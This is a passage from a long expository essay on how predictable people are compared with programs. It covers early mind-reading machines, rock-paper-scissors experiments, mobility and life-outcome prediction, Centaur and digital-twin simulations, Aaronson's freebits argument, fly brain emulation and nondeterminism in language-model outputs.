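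Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler version with about half as many relays. In a 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), he defined the eight situations by the player's wins and changes instead of the machine's. For each situation, the machine stored what the player had done next on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

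Suppose a player loses with left, switches to right and wins. If she repeated her winning choice the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that she will repeat it now, so it chooses right. Its memory holds two binary digits for each of eight situations, 16 in total.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%. That is a small edge over the 50% expected by chance, but luck alone would produce one this large less than once in ten billion tries. Reports of Shannon's machine are vaguer. Poole writes in *Book review*, which covers a book by the science writer William Poundstone, that it "beat all comers". According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Poundstone says Shannon himself was the only exception.

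The exception makes sense, because a player who knows the rule and can remember all 16 digits should win three rounds out of four. Whenever the machine has recorded the same response twice in a row in a situation, it makes a definite prediction, and the player can win for certain by doing the opposite. The machine's memory for that situation then holds two different responses, so next time it chooses at random and the player wins half the time. If she repeats her latest response in that round, she sets up another certain win. Nobody can do better, because two certain wins never come in a row in the same situation.

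Bell Labs also connected the two machines to each other, and Shannon's won about 55 rounds to 45. When Breazu and colleagues simulated both in software, Shannon's again won more often, averaging 113 wins in 200 rounds. They then wrote a predictor that searches the whole game for the longest earlier stretch resembling the latest rounds, and it beat both machines by about the same margin. It usually beat people too, though they give no figures because the results varied so much between people.

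Later programs did better than 53%. Aaronson describes a simple one he wrote that correctly guessed the next key about 70% of the time as students at Berkeley repeatedly typed "f" or "d". Neither result required a predictor more powerful than its target, since a box with 16 bits of memory has far fewer resources than a human brain. But the predictor loses its advantage if the player chooses at random, for example by flipping a coin. When a computer player chose at random against Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project that combines 26 predictors, the program's error rate was 50%.

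### Rock, paper, scissors over 300 rounds

Random play is also safe in rock, paper, scissors, where each of the three options beats one of the others and loses to the third. KALW (2014), a radio station in San Francisco, reported on a tournament in which 360 students at Zhejiang University played 300 rounds each in groups of six and were paid for every win. The students looked random at first glance, choosing each option about a third of the time. But a student who had just won was more likely to make the same choice again, so a predictor could gain something from the order of the choices.

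In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) had each pair of people play 300 rounds together, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. If both players had chosen at random, their win totals would have differed by about 11.3 on average. The average difference across the 58 pairs was 19.3, so some players were clearly exploiting their opponents. Their wins did not come in streaks, which suggests that they had noticed a stable bias rather than short-lived patterns.

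Brockbank and Vul then calculated how far ahead an ideal opponent could have finished. The strongest pattern involved how a player had last changed their choice and whether that change had won. By this calculation, such patterns could give an opponent a lead of up to about 90 wins. That estimate is too high, because the same 300 rounds are used both to find the patterns and to count the wins. Even a perfectly random player produces accidental patterns, which at this level of detail would seem to be worth about 44 wins.

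A fairer test is to make predictions during the game. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had 192 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program counted one kind of pattern in the student's play and chose the move that would beat the student's most likely next move.

The two simplest programs kept only three counts, such as how often the student repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move it beats. People finished ahead in 17 of 21 games against one and 22 of 26 against the other. To win, a student had to work out which move the program would predict, then play the move that beat its response. Against three programs with nine counts, people roughly broke even or did slightly better. The three programs with 27 counts all beat people on average, the best of them by about 50 wins. Only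 4 of 20 students tied or finished ahead against one of the two strongest programs, and only 4 of 26 did so against the other.

So the limit on what people could hide was between nine and 27 counts. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) found a similar limit on what people could detect. They exploited simple move-to-move patterns in a program's play but had trouble with more complicated ones.

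### Why people are bad at acting randomly

One reason is that most people have the wrong idea of what random sequences look like. When psychologists ask for a series of imaginary coin tosses, people make the numbers of heads and tails too equal, avoid long runs and alternate too often. A real coin toss differs from the previous toss half the time. If someone switches 60% of the time, a predictor that always guesses the opposite of their last toss will be right 60% of the time.

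But Brockbank and Vul argue in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) that this cannot be the whole explanation. People's moves also depend on what the opponent did and who won, which would be odd if they were only trying to look random. Some of these reactions may be simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won, but Brockbank and Vul think that people are mostly trying to outwit each other and that this leaves patterns in their moves. Trying to outwit an opponent can be sensible, because a random player only breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. In tournaments between programs, random strategies often do badly because they never take advantage of a weak opponent.

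Feedback helps people act more randomly. In a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer, people repeatedly produced series using only two digits and saw how these scored on several statistical measures of randomness. Eventually those measures could not distinguish their series from a computer's random series. The result applies only to the measures they practised on, and a better test might still have found a pattern.

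Competition also makes people less predictable. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people produced more random series when playing matching pennies than when simply asked for one. Incentives seem to have a weaker effect. In one rock, paper, scissors experiment, the tendency to repeat a move shrank as wins became more valuable relative to ties, but the students in Zhejiang kept their habits even when playing for money.

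Professional athletes have both practice and strong incentives. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that footballers chose the direction of their penalty kicks almost as game theory recommends, with no detectable dependence on earlier kicks. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that leading tennis players at tournaments such as Wimbledon served to each side in nearly ideal proportions, but switched sides a little too often, which would have given a slight advantage to a receiver who remembered earlier serves.

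### Where a phone user will be in an hour

Most behaviour is not an attempt to outwit anyone, so it should be easier to predict. The most quoted figure is 93%, from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* by Song, Qu and colleagues (2010). They studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users, which gave the nearest phone mast each time they made or received a call or text. They asked how well any predictor could name the mast a person would be near in the next hour from the person's past locations.

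Their method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is zero if a person is always in the same place, one bit if two places are equally likely, and six bits if 64 are. When the places have unequal probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all places. Regular routines reduce it further, because knowing that someone has just left the office makes some places much more likely than others.

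If a typical user in the study had been equally likely to be at any of the places they visited at every hour, the entropy of their location would have been about six bits. Song and colleagues estimated the real entropy from how often stretches of each person's history recurred. It was only about 0.8 bits, less than the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely places.

To get from entropy to accuracy, suppose that a predictor is right a fraction Π of the time, and that someone who knows its guesses wants to write down where the person really was. For each hour they must first record whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, they must also record which of the other N − 1 places was the true one. On average this takes at most

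H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

bits, where H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. This total cannot be less than the real entropy, or the notes would not contain enough information to recover the person's movements. With 64 places and a predictor that is right 93% of the time, the formula gives 0.78 bits, almost exactly the measured entropy. At 95% it gives only 0.59 bits, which is too few. No predictor with access to the same history can therefore be right much more than 93% of the time. Mathematicians call this Fano's inequality.

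Song and colleagues calculated the limit for each user separately. It was close to 93% for most users and below 80% for almost none. People who travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed in one neighbourhood.

The 93% is an upper limit, and no predictor in the study reached it. Song and colleagues found that people were at their usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time. The limit is also an estimate, since about 70% of the hours in a typical user's records were blank. In a later study of phone users in Ivory Coast, Xin Lu and colleagues estimated the limit at 88%, and simple models that predicted the next location from the last few were right about 87% of the time for one class of users.

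Both figures are high in large part because people usually stay in the same place from one hour to the next. Suppose someone changes location four times a day. A predictor that always guesses the same place as an hour ago will be right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83%. If it instead predicts every five minutes that the person hasn't moved, it will be right 284 times out of 288, or nearly 99%, even though it still misses all four moves.

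In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017) removed this effect by asking where a person would go next, regardless of when. They used GPS data from 604 people in Copenhagen. The upper limit on predictability was above 90% for a person's location in the next time interval, but 71% for the next place they went.

One reason for the lower figure is that people often go to new places. In *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (2018), Cuttone, Lehmann and González found that 20% to 25% of moves were to somewhere the person had not been before during the study. A predictor that chooses only from a person's past locations gets all of these wrong, so it can be right about at most 75% to 80% of moves.

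Even when a player's entropy is low, it does not determine how much a predictor can gain. Brockbank and Vul give an example with two players of rock, paper, scissors. One plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, while the other plays rock 60%, paper 10% and scissors 30%. Both have an entropy of 1.3 bits, against a maximum of 1.6. But an opponent who always plays paper will, on average, finish 50 wins ahead per hundred rounds against the first player and only 30 ahead against the second.

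### Thirteen thousand facts about a family

Predicting what will happen to a person years later is much harder. The best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families and tested the children from birth to age nine, producing 12,942 variables for 4,242 families, though many answers were missing.

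When the children were 15, the researchers collected new data and kept part of it secret. They invited anyone to use the earlier data to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Teams could use any method, and many of the 160 that submitted valid predictions used machine learning. They were given the true outcomes for half the families to learn from, and the organisers scored them on outcomes they had not seen.

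The score compares a team's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. These were the best scores that any team achieved:

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 |
| School grades | 0.19 |
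| Grit | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Job training | 0.05 |
| Loss of a job | 0.03 |

Because the score uses squared errors, even the better results are less impressive than they look. An R² of 0.23 reduces the typical error by only about 12%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. Suppose that 6% of families are evicted. A forecaster with well-calibrated odds and an R² of 0.05 would give most families a risk within about five percentage points of that average. One family's risk might be 2% and another's 11%, which could help a charity decide where to send advisers, but neither family could tell from its forecast whether it would be evicted.

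The best teams, with their complicated methods, did only slightly better than a simple regression that Salganik and colleagues had also tried. The regression used four variables. Three were about the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams also tended to make the same mistakes, so the accuracy of a prediction depended more on the family than on who was predicting.

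Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the errors into two kinds. Some are due to things missing from the data, including everything that happened after the child turned nine, such as a relative dying or a neighbour starting to help with homework. Others are due to having too few families to learn from, since an algorithm with thousands of variables and a few thousand examples will miss many real patterns.

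A larger study could reduce the second kind of error, so the Challenge does not show that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle. But even with a great deal of information about a child's first nine years, the methods available at the time could predict little about what would happen to a particular family six years later.

### Centaur and its critics

Newer systems try to predict a much wider range of human choices with a single model. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection covers more than 60,000 people and ten million choices. They then trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices.

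Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen in training. For each choice, they recorded the probability the model had given the person's actual choice. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untrained Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. In probabilities, Centaur typically gave the actual choice about 64%, Llama 56% and the specialised models 57%. An even guess between two options gives 50%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in nearly every experiment, but its predictions were still far from certain.

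Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data, including ones where Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option. Critics soon questioned what it had learned. Before each prediction, Centaur is given all the person's earlier choices in the experiment, so it can use the same kind of habits that Shannon's machine did, without understanding the task.

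Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They removed the instructions from the text, or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. A person given that order would choose J every time. Yet on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, which means it was making little use of the instructions and relying heavily on patterns in the earlier choices. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less serious for someone who only wants predictions.

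Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than simulating a whole participant. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but when it continued from its own choices instead of a real person's, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall lists of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven.

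### Simulating particular people

Other researchers have tried to predict how particular people will answer survey questions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart.

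The second round matters because people gave the same answer as before only about 81% of the time. The simulations matched people's first answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often as people matched their own. Simulations based only on basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views matched them 71% as often. The interview therefore closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency. The simulations did less well in economic games, where people decided how much money to share with others or entrust to them. In those games, the correlation between simulated and real choices was about two-thirds as strong as the correlation between people's choices in the two rounds.

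*Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Toubia, Gui and colleagues, found a similar result using written answers instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 people about 500 questions and repeated some of them later. Simulations based on the earlier answers were right about 72% of the time, while the people were consistent about 82% of the time.

These percentages make the simulations look better than they are, because the baseline is high on questions that most people answer the same way. Correlation avoids this problem by measuring whether the simulations give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves.

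Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel and compared their answers on 164 questions with those of their simulations. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so the simulations accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people, close to the weaker scores in the Fragile Families Challenge. Detailed personal data made the simulations somewhat better at ranking people, but little better at predicting a particular person's exact answer. The simulations' answers also varied less than people's.

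The two results are compatible. Park and colleagues mostly asked about settled opinions and circumstances, which often come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life. Peng and colleagues asked about many situations that the earlier data did not cover. Knowing that a woman is religious and votes Republican may not help much in predicting how she will react to an unfamiliar advertisement.

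Models predict people's average responses better than individual ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict treatment effects, such as how much a message would change people's opinions, in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so the model could not simply have remembered the results.

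### Habits, averages and single events

Averages are easier to predict than individual outcomes because individual surprises tend to cancel out. If each of 100,000 families independently has a 6% risk of eviction, the total will usually be within 150 of 6,000, an error of less than 3%, even if nobody can say which families will be evicted. Surprises do not cancel out when one cause affects many people at once. A recession or a change in the law could add thousands of evictions, and a forecaster who had not foreseen it would get the total badly wrong.

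Habits are predictable for a different reason: the same person faces the same situation again and again. A phone company's records show someone leaving home on dozens of Monday mornings, and a game of 300 rounds gives a program 300 examples of how one player reacts. A job loss or an eviction may appear only once in the record. Predicting it then requires data from other people, whose circumstances are never quite the same, and the outcome also depends on employers, landlords and illnesses that the data doesn't cover. Even someone who could predict a brain exactly from a complete copy would still need to know what outside events would affect the brain's owner.

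The claim that people are less predictable than programs is therefore true of some comparisons and false of others. No known method predicts a person as reliably as replay predicts a deterministic program with known code, state and input. But a program can be harder to predict than a person when the predictor has only black-box access and limited computing power. A 16-bit machine from 1953 could find patterns in human choices, but no predictor in this section would do better than chance against a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The fairest human comparison with such a function is someone who tries hard to be unpredictable without a coin, and most people in that position lose.

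## Copying a program and copying a brain

People who try to be unpredictable mostly lose to simple programs, but those programs only exploit habits. People could still be less predictable than programs in a way that such contests don't test. Anyone with enough access to a computer can save a running program and rerun it from that point as often as they like. The adversary that beat KataGo had this kind of advantage, since it practised against an unchanging copy. If nobody can do the same with a brain, replay can't be used to predict people.

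Aaronson has worked out this argument in the most detail. He asks what the world would have to be like for brains to be impossible to copy in principle. He does not claim that they are, and he remains sceptical of his answer.

### A machine that somebody could build

Aaronson thinks that calling an event "determined" means very little by itself. No observation could refute a believer who says that God has an encyclopedia listing every future event, or a determinist who adds hidden facts to the present state of the world until it fixes everything that follows. He therefore asks whether a machine that obeys the laws of physics could learn enough about a person, without destroying them, to predict what they will do.

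This question divides compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist in a world governed by impersonal laws. Strong compatibilists say that a person in such a world could have free will even if a machine predicted all their choices and they could check the predictions afterwards. Weak compatibilists say only that the laws leave room for free will, and accept that such a machine might rule it out. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one, because he finds it hard to see why anyone would call the person free if the machine existed. Others would answer that the person still chose for their own reasons, as John Smith did when he made his omelette.

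The familiar obstacles do not rule out such a machine. Bob can defy a prediction only if he hears it, and Alice, the predictor, needs only slightly more computing power than he has. Ismael's point that a predictor cannot know about everything that is about to reach the target applies to laptops as much as to brains. If people have a special protection from prediction, it must be that Alice cannot get the information she needs from Bob's brain.

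### What Newcomb's predictor would have to contain

How much information that is depends on what she wants to predict. Aaronson approaches this through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. As in Drescher's variant, the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and the second box holds $1,000. But this predictor has played hundreds of times without being wrong, so people who take only the closed box get $1,000,000, even though the contents are already fixed when they choose.

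Tossing a coin doesn't get round the problem, as Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, shows with a short calculation. Suppose you take one box with probability p, and the predictor, which knows p but not how the coin will land, fills the closed box with the same probability. Your average winnings in dollars are

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000 + 999,000p

This is highest when p is 1, so you still do best by always taking one box, even if the predictor knows only p.

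His solution relies on the fact that you could base your choice on anything. In his example, a player remembers a counsellor named Andrew at Camp Kirkville and some candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to know which memory would come to mind and what the player would do with it. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict anything else about you too. He concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of you. In that case, you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy. If you are the copy, your choice affects what goes into the box without influencing the past, so you should take one box.

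A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor needs to foresee only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If this solution became famous, he added, the predictor would only need to check whether the player knew and accepted it. Another commenter doubted that people can base a decision on any aspect of their experience. Aaronson replied to Wolfgang that he was defining a complete emulation of you as anything that can predict your behaviour, which settles the matter only by definition. His better reply was that a player could base the choice on any memory, so the predictor must account for all of them.

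That reply works for a predictor that must succeed however the player chooses, but not for one that has merely been right a few hundred times. Most players may have settled views about the puzzle, which a questionnaire would reveal. Even a predictor that must always be right might need less than a full copy, just as fourteen calculations can replace the 47 million steps of the five-state record machine. But nobody knows of such a shortcut for a whole person, so complete prediction seems to depend on being able to copy a brain.

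### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Digital memory is easy to copy because each digit is in one of two clearly different states, and a device can read it without changing it. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a combination of the two, written a·0 + b·1, where the numbers a and b determine the odds of measuring 0 or 1. The measurement gives a single digit and destroys the rest of the information about a and b.

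According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can turn one qubit in an unknown state into two qubits in that state. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what a process does to a combination is the combination of what it does to each part. The machine must therefore turn a·0 + b·1 into

a·00 + b·11

Two true copies would instead be

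(a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1) = a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11

The middle terms disappear only if a or b is zero, which means the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1 to begin with.

The no-cloning theorem is established physics with practical uses. In quantum key distribution, for example, an eavesdropper who measures the qubits that carry a secret key leaves detectable errors. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can still prepare it again. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to a distant place, but the sender's measurement destroys the original. In principle, a machine might send Bob's exact quantum state to Mars, but it could not leave the same state on Earth.

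However, the theorem also applies to laptops. Nobody can copy a laptop's exact quantum state, but a backup still works because the programs depend only on the digits. Aaronson does not think the brain is a quantum computer, because it is too hot and wet for delicate quantum states to last. The theorem would protect Bob from prediction only if details too small to copy could change what he decides.

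### From a single photon to a decision

Chaos might make that possible. A neuron fires when incoming signals push it over a threshold, and firing depends on channels in its membrane that let sodium ions through. Neuroscientists model these channels as opening and closing at random. Aaronson imagines a photon that disturbs a few molecules near one channel. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and Bob changes his mind. Aaronson considers this plausible but unproved. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules.

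Even if the story is right, it would not give Aaronson the kind of uncertainty he is looking for, which nobody can reliably turn into odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A chaotic system without quantum effects is still deterministic, and no known principle stops a predictor from measuring it more and more precisely. Quantum randomness makes exact prediction impossible, but physicists can state the odds that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour, and Aaronson counts accurate odds as a prediction. He illustrates the difference between known odds and Knightian uncertainty with two faulty programs. One fails when its random number generator returns 3456, which is rare and has a known probability. The other fails when a user types 3456, and its programmer cannot give the odds because that may be the only number the user cares about.

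He finds only one possible source of such uncertainty in physics, which is the state in which the universe began. He calls a qubit a "freebit" if even the best possible predictor could not learn its odds, because its history goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything the predictor could have measured harmlessly. Most qubits aren't freebits. If a photon comes from a laser in the next room, for instance, the predictor can inspect the laser and calculate the odds.

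Freebits are speculation. Aaronson discusses as candidates the photons of the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has crossed space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He notes two problems: a predictor might have been able to measure the hot gas that emitted the photons, and a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably not lose their freedom. He also suggests that we may regard a choice as the cause of a freebit's earlier state, so that some causes come after their effects. He avoids contradictions by restricting this to microscopic details that have left no record, but no experiment supports the idea.

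The proposal is at least falsifiable. It would be wrong if people turned out to be as predictable as comets, or if a predictor could trace every relevant photon to a source it could measure. It would also be wrong if a microscopic event took too long to affect a decision (Aaronson would accept ten seconds, but not a year), or if the event left other traces from which a predictor could work out what happened.

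### Advertisers, butterflies and a gerbil

One objection is that advertisers already predict people well enough to make money. Aaronson also cites an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press, and were right about 60% of the time. He replies that predicting some choices is very different from predicting all of them. A machine might predict what Bob will eat for dinner and which socks he will wear but regularly miss the decisions that change his life. He points out that investors and intelligence analysts are often taken by surprise. This answers the objection, but it is not evidence for freebits. Missing information is enough to explain most such failures, as it probably was for many of those in the Fragile Families Challenge.

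The noise in neurons may also not matter for decisions. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of larger features that contains everything relevant to memory and thought. These features might be the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. An ordinary computer would have to be able to model this layer, and smaller events could affect it only as noise with known odds. If the layer exists, a scanner could copy it and ignore the rest, as a laptop backup does.

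Weather probably works this way. Suppose the best possible measurements give a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One extra butterfly could make the difference between a storm and no storm, but it would hardly change the 23%, which is already an average over a huge number of possible histories. Aaronson thinks the brain may be different, because a tiny push can make a neuron near its threshold fire, and a single bad decision can affect the rest of a person's life. But if the jostling of molecules already makes the neuron's firing uncertain, one more photon may hardly change the odds that it fires, and only measurements of real neurons can settle whether the brain differs from the weather in this way.

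If the noise does have known odds, Alice could run a copy of Bob a thousand times from the same moment. If the copy ordered tea in 700 runs and coffee in 300, she would give tea a 70% probability. By Aaronson's standard, Bob would be as predictable as a radioactive atom. He would still be harder to predict than a deterministic program by the stricter standard of predicting every act correctly.

However, a program can have that advantage too. Many computers contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random digits. If a program uses those digits, running a copy in advance can reveal only how likely each result is. Claim 3 is therefore strongest when applied to a comparison between people and deterministic programs.

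Aaronson considers a version of this point the most serious objection to freebits. In his thought experiment, a deterministic AI converses as well as a person. Sensors turn the movements of a gerbil in a separate box into digits, which the AI uses to choose between equally good options. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, so do the AI's choices. Without the gerbil, the AI would converse just as intelligently but would lose its supposed freedom. It seems equally absurd that a gerbil or similar noise inside a skull could make this difference.

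Aaronson replies that an engineer can replace the gerbil with another source of digits and leave the program as it was, whereas it may be impossible to separate a brain's noise from its thinking. That may be right, but it does not separate people from machines in general, because somebody might build a machine whose noise is just as hard to separate from its computation. Aaronson himself mentions research on quantum copy-protection, which has shown that, in at least a few special cases, an object can respond usefully to its users while hiding the information they would need to predict its later responses.

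### How far brain copying has come

Even if physics permits copying a person, present methods are nowhere near doing it. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one.

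An emulation needs a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers preserve the brain of a dead animal, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. This violates Aaronson's requirement that the predictor not destroy its target. Researchers also need recordings from living brains, because the connections alone do not show how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

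The fruit fly has given the best results so far. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from the fly's connectome. When a neuron in the model fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections. This change fades over time, but if a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold first, that neuron fires too. The model has one adjustable number, the strength of a single connection. Everything else comes from the connectome, earlier measurements and predictions of which chemical signal each neuron uses.

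Shiu and colleagues tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the region that controls feeding. They used it to predict whether stimulating each type would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and then used light to stimulate the same neurons in live flies. The model predicted a response for 11 types, and ten of them produced one. It predicted no response for the other 95, but four of them produced one anyway. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Always guessing "no response" would have been right 87% of the time, with 14 errors compared to the model's five.

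This success depended on the connectome. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so a neuron that quietens others has no effect unless those others are being stimulated. This may be why the model missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom. The model also leaves out chemical signals that change how neurons respond, and Usnea, another type it got wrong, seems to depend on those signals.

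These predictions describe what a type of neuron does in flies generally. The model does not include how hungry a particular fly is or what it has learned, so it cannot predict that fly's next move. Similarly, an engineer who had a partial design of the tea automaton but did not know the positions of the cogs could not predict the automaton's next move.

Later projects have given the model a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The program passes information between the brain model and a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. But the engineers chose by hand how strongly certain neurons affect the body, and the program that moves the legs learned by imitating real flies. Eon Systems says that what the fly sees has little effect on its behaviour so far, and that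 learning and hormones are largely missing. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, describes a virtual fly controlled by a network trained on recordings of real flies, rather than by a connectome. It walks and flies realistically.

Realistic movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy of a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained a network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs.

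Comparing the activity of individual neurons is a better test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a newer Janelia model that researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. The model connects the neurons in the fly's nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Artificially activating these neurons also made the virtual fly turn.

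Work on human brains is much less advanced. Stanford researchers plan to collect data over five years and use it to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

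## Predicting what a language model will do

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its output depends mainly on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on a fairly short program that combines them with the text so far. If a model's files are public, anyone with enough disk space can copy them. That person then has the exact value of every weight and can inspect every intermediate result of the calculation. Nobody can yet copy a human brain, and no neuroscientist can examine even a fly's brain this completely.

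Yet nobody can predict the model's reply by reading its weights. In decode6, a reader can see which lines find the last column, but the weights contain no such lines. Nobody wrote the model's rules for answering, because training changed the weights a little at a time until the model's continuations improved. So although its developers have complete access to the code, they mostly study the model as psychologists study people, by asking it questions and counting the answers.

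### Where the variation comes from

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a token i with score z(i) is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j)

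T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens have any chance of being picked, and the first scores two points higher than the second. The software picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

Two runs of the same question at a temperature of 1 will usually give different replies. A predictor that knows the seed can still replay a run, because the software normally picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator. In practice, replies often differ even at a temperature of 0, where the picks are no longer random and the same question should always get the same reply.

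*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and there were more splits later. The most common reply came up 78 times, so the best guess at the whole reply would have been right 7.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the best guess at the 103rd token.

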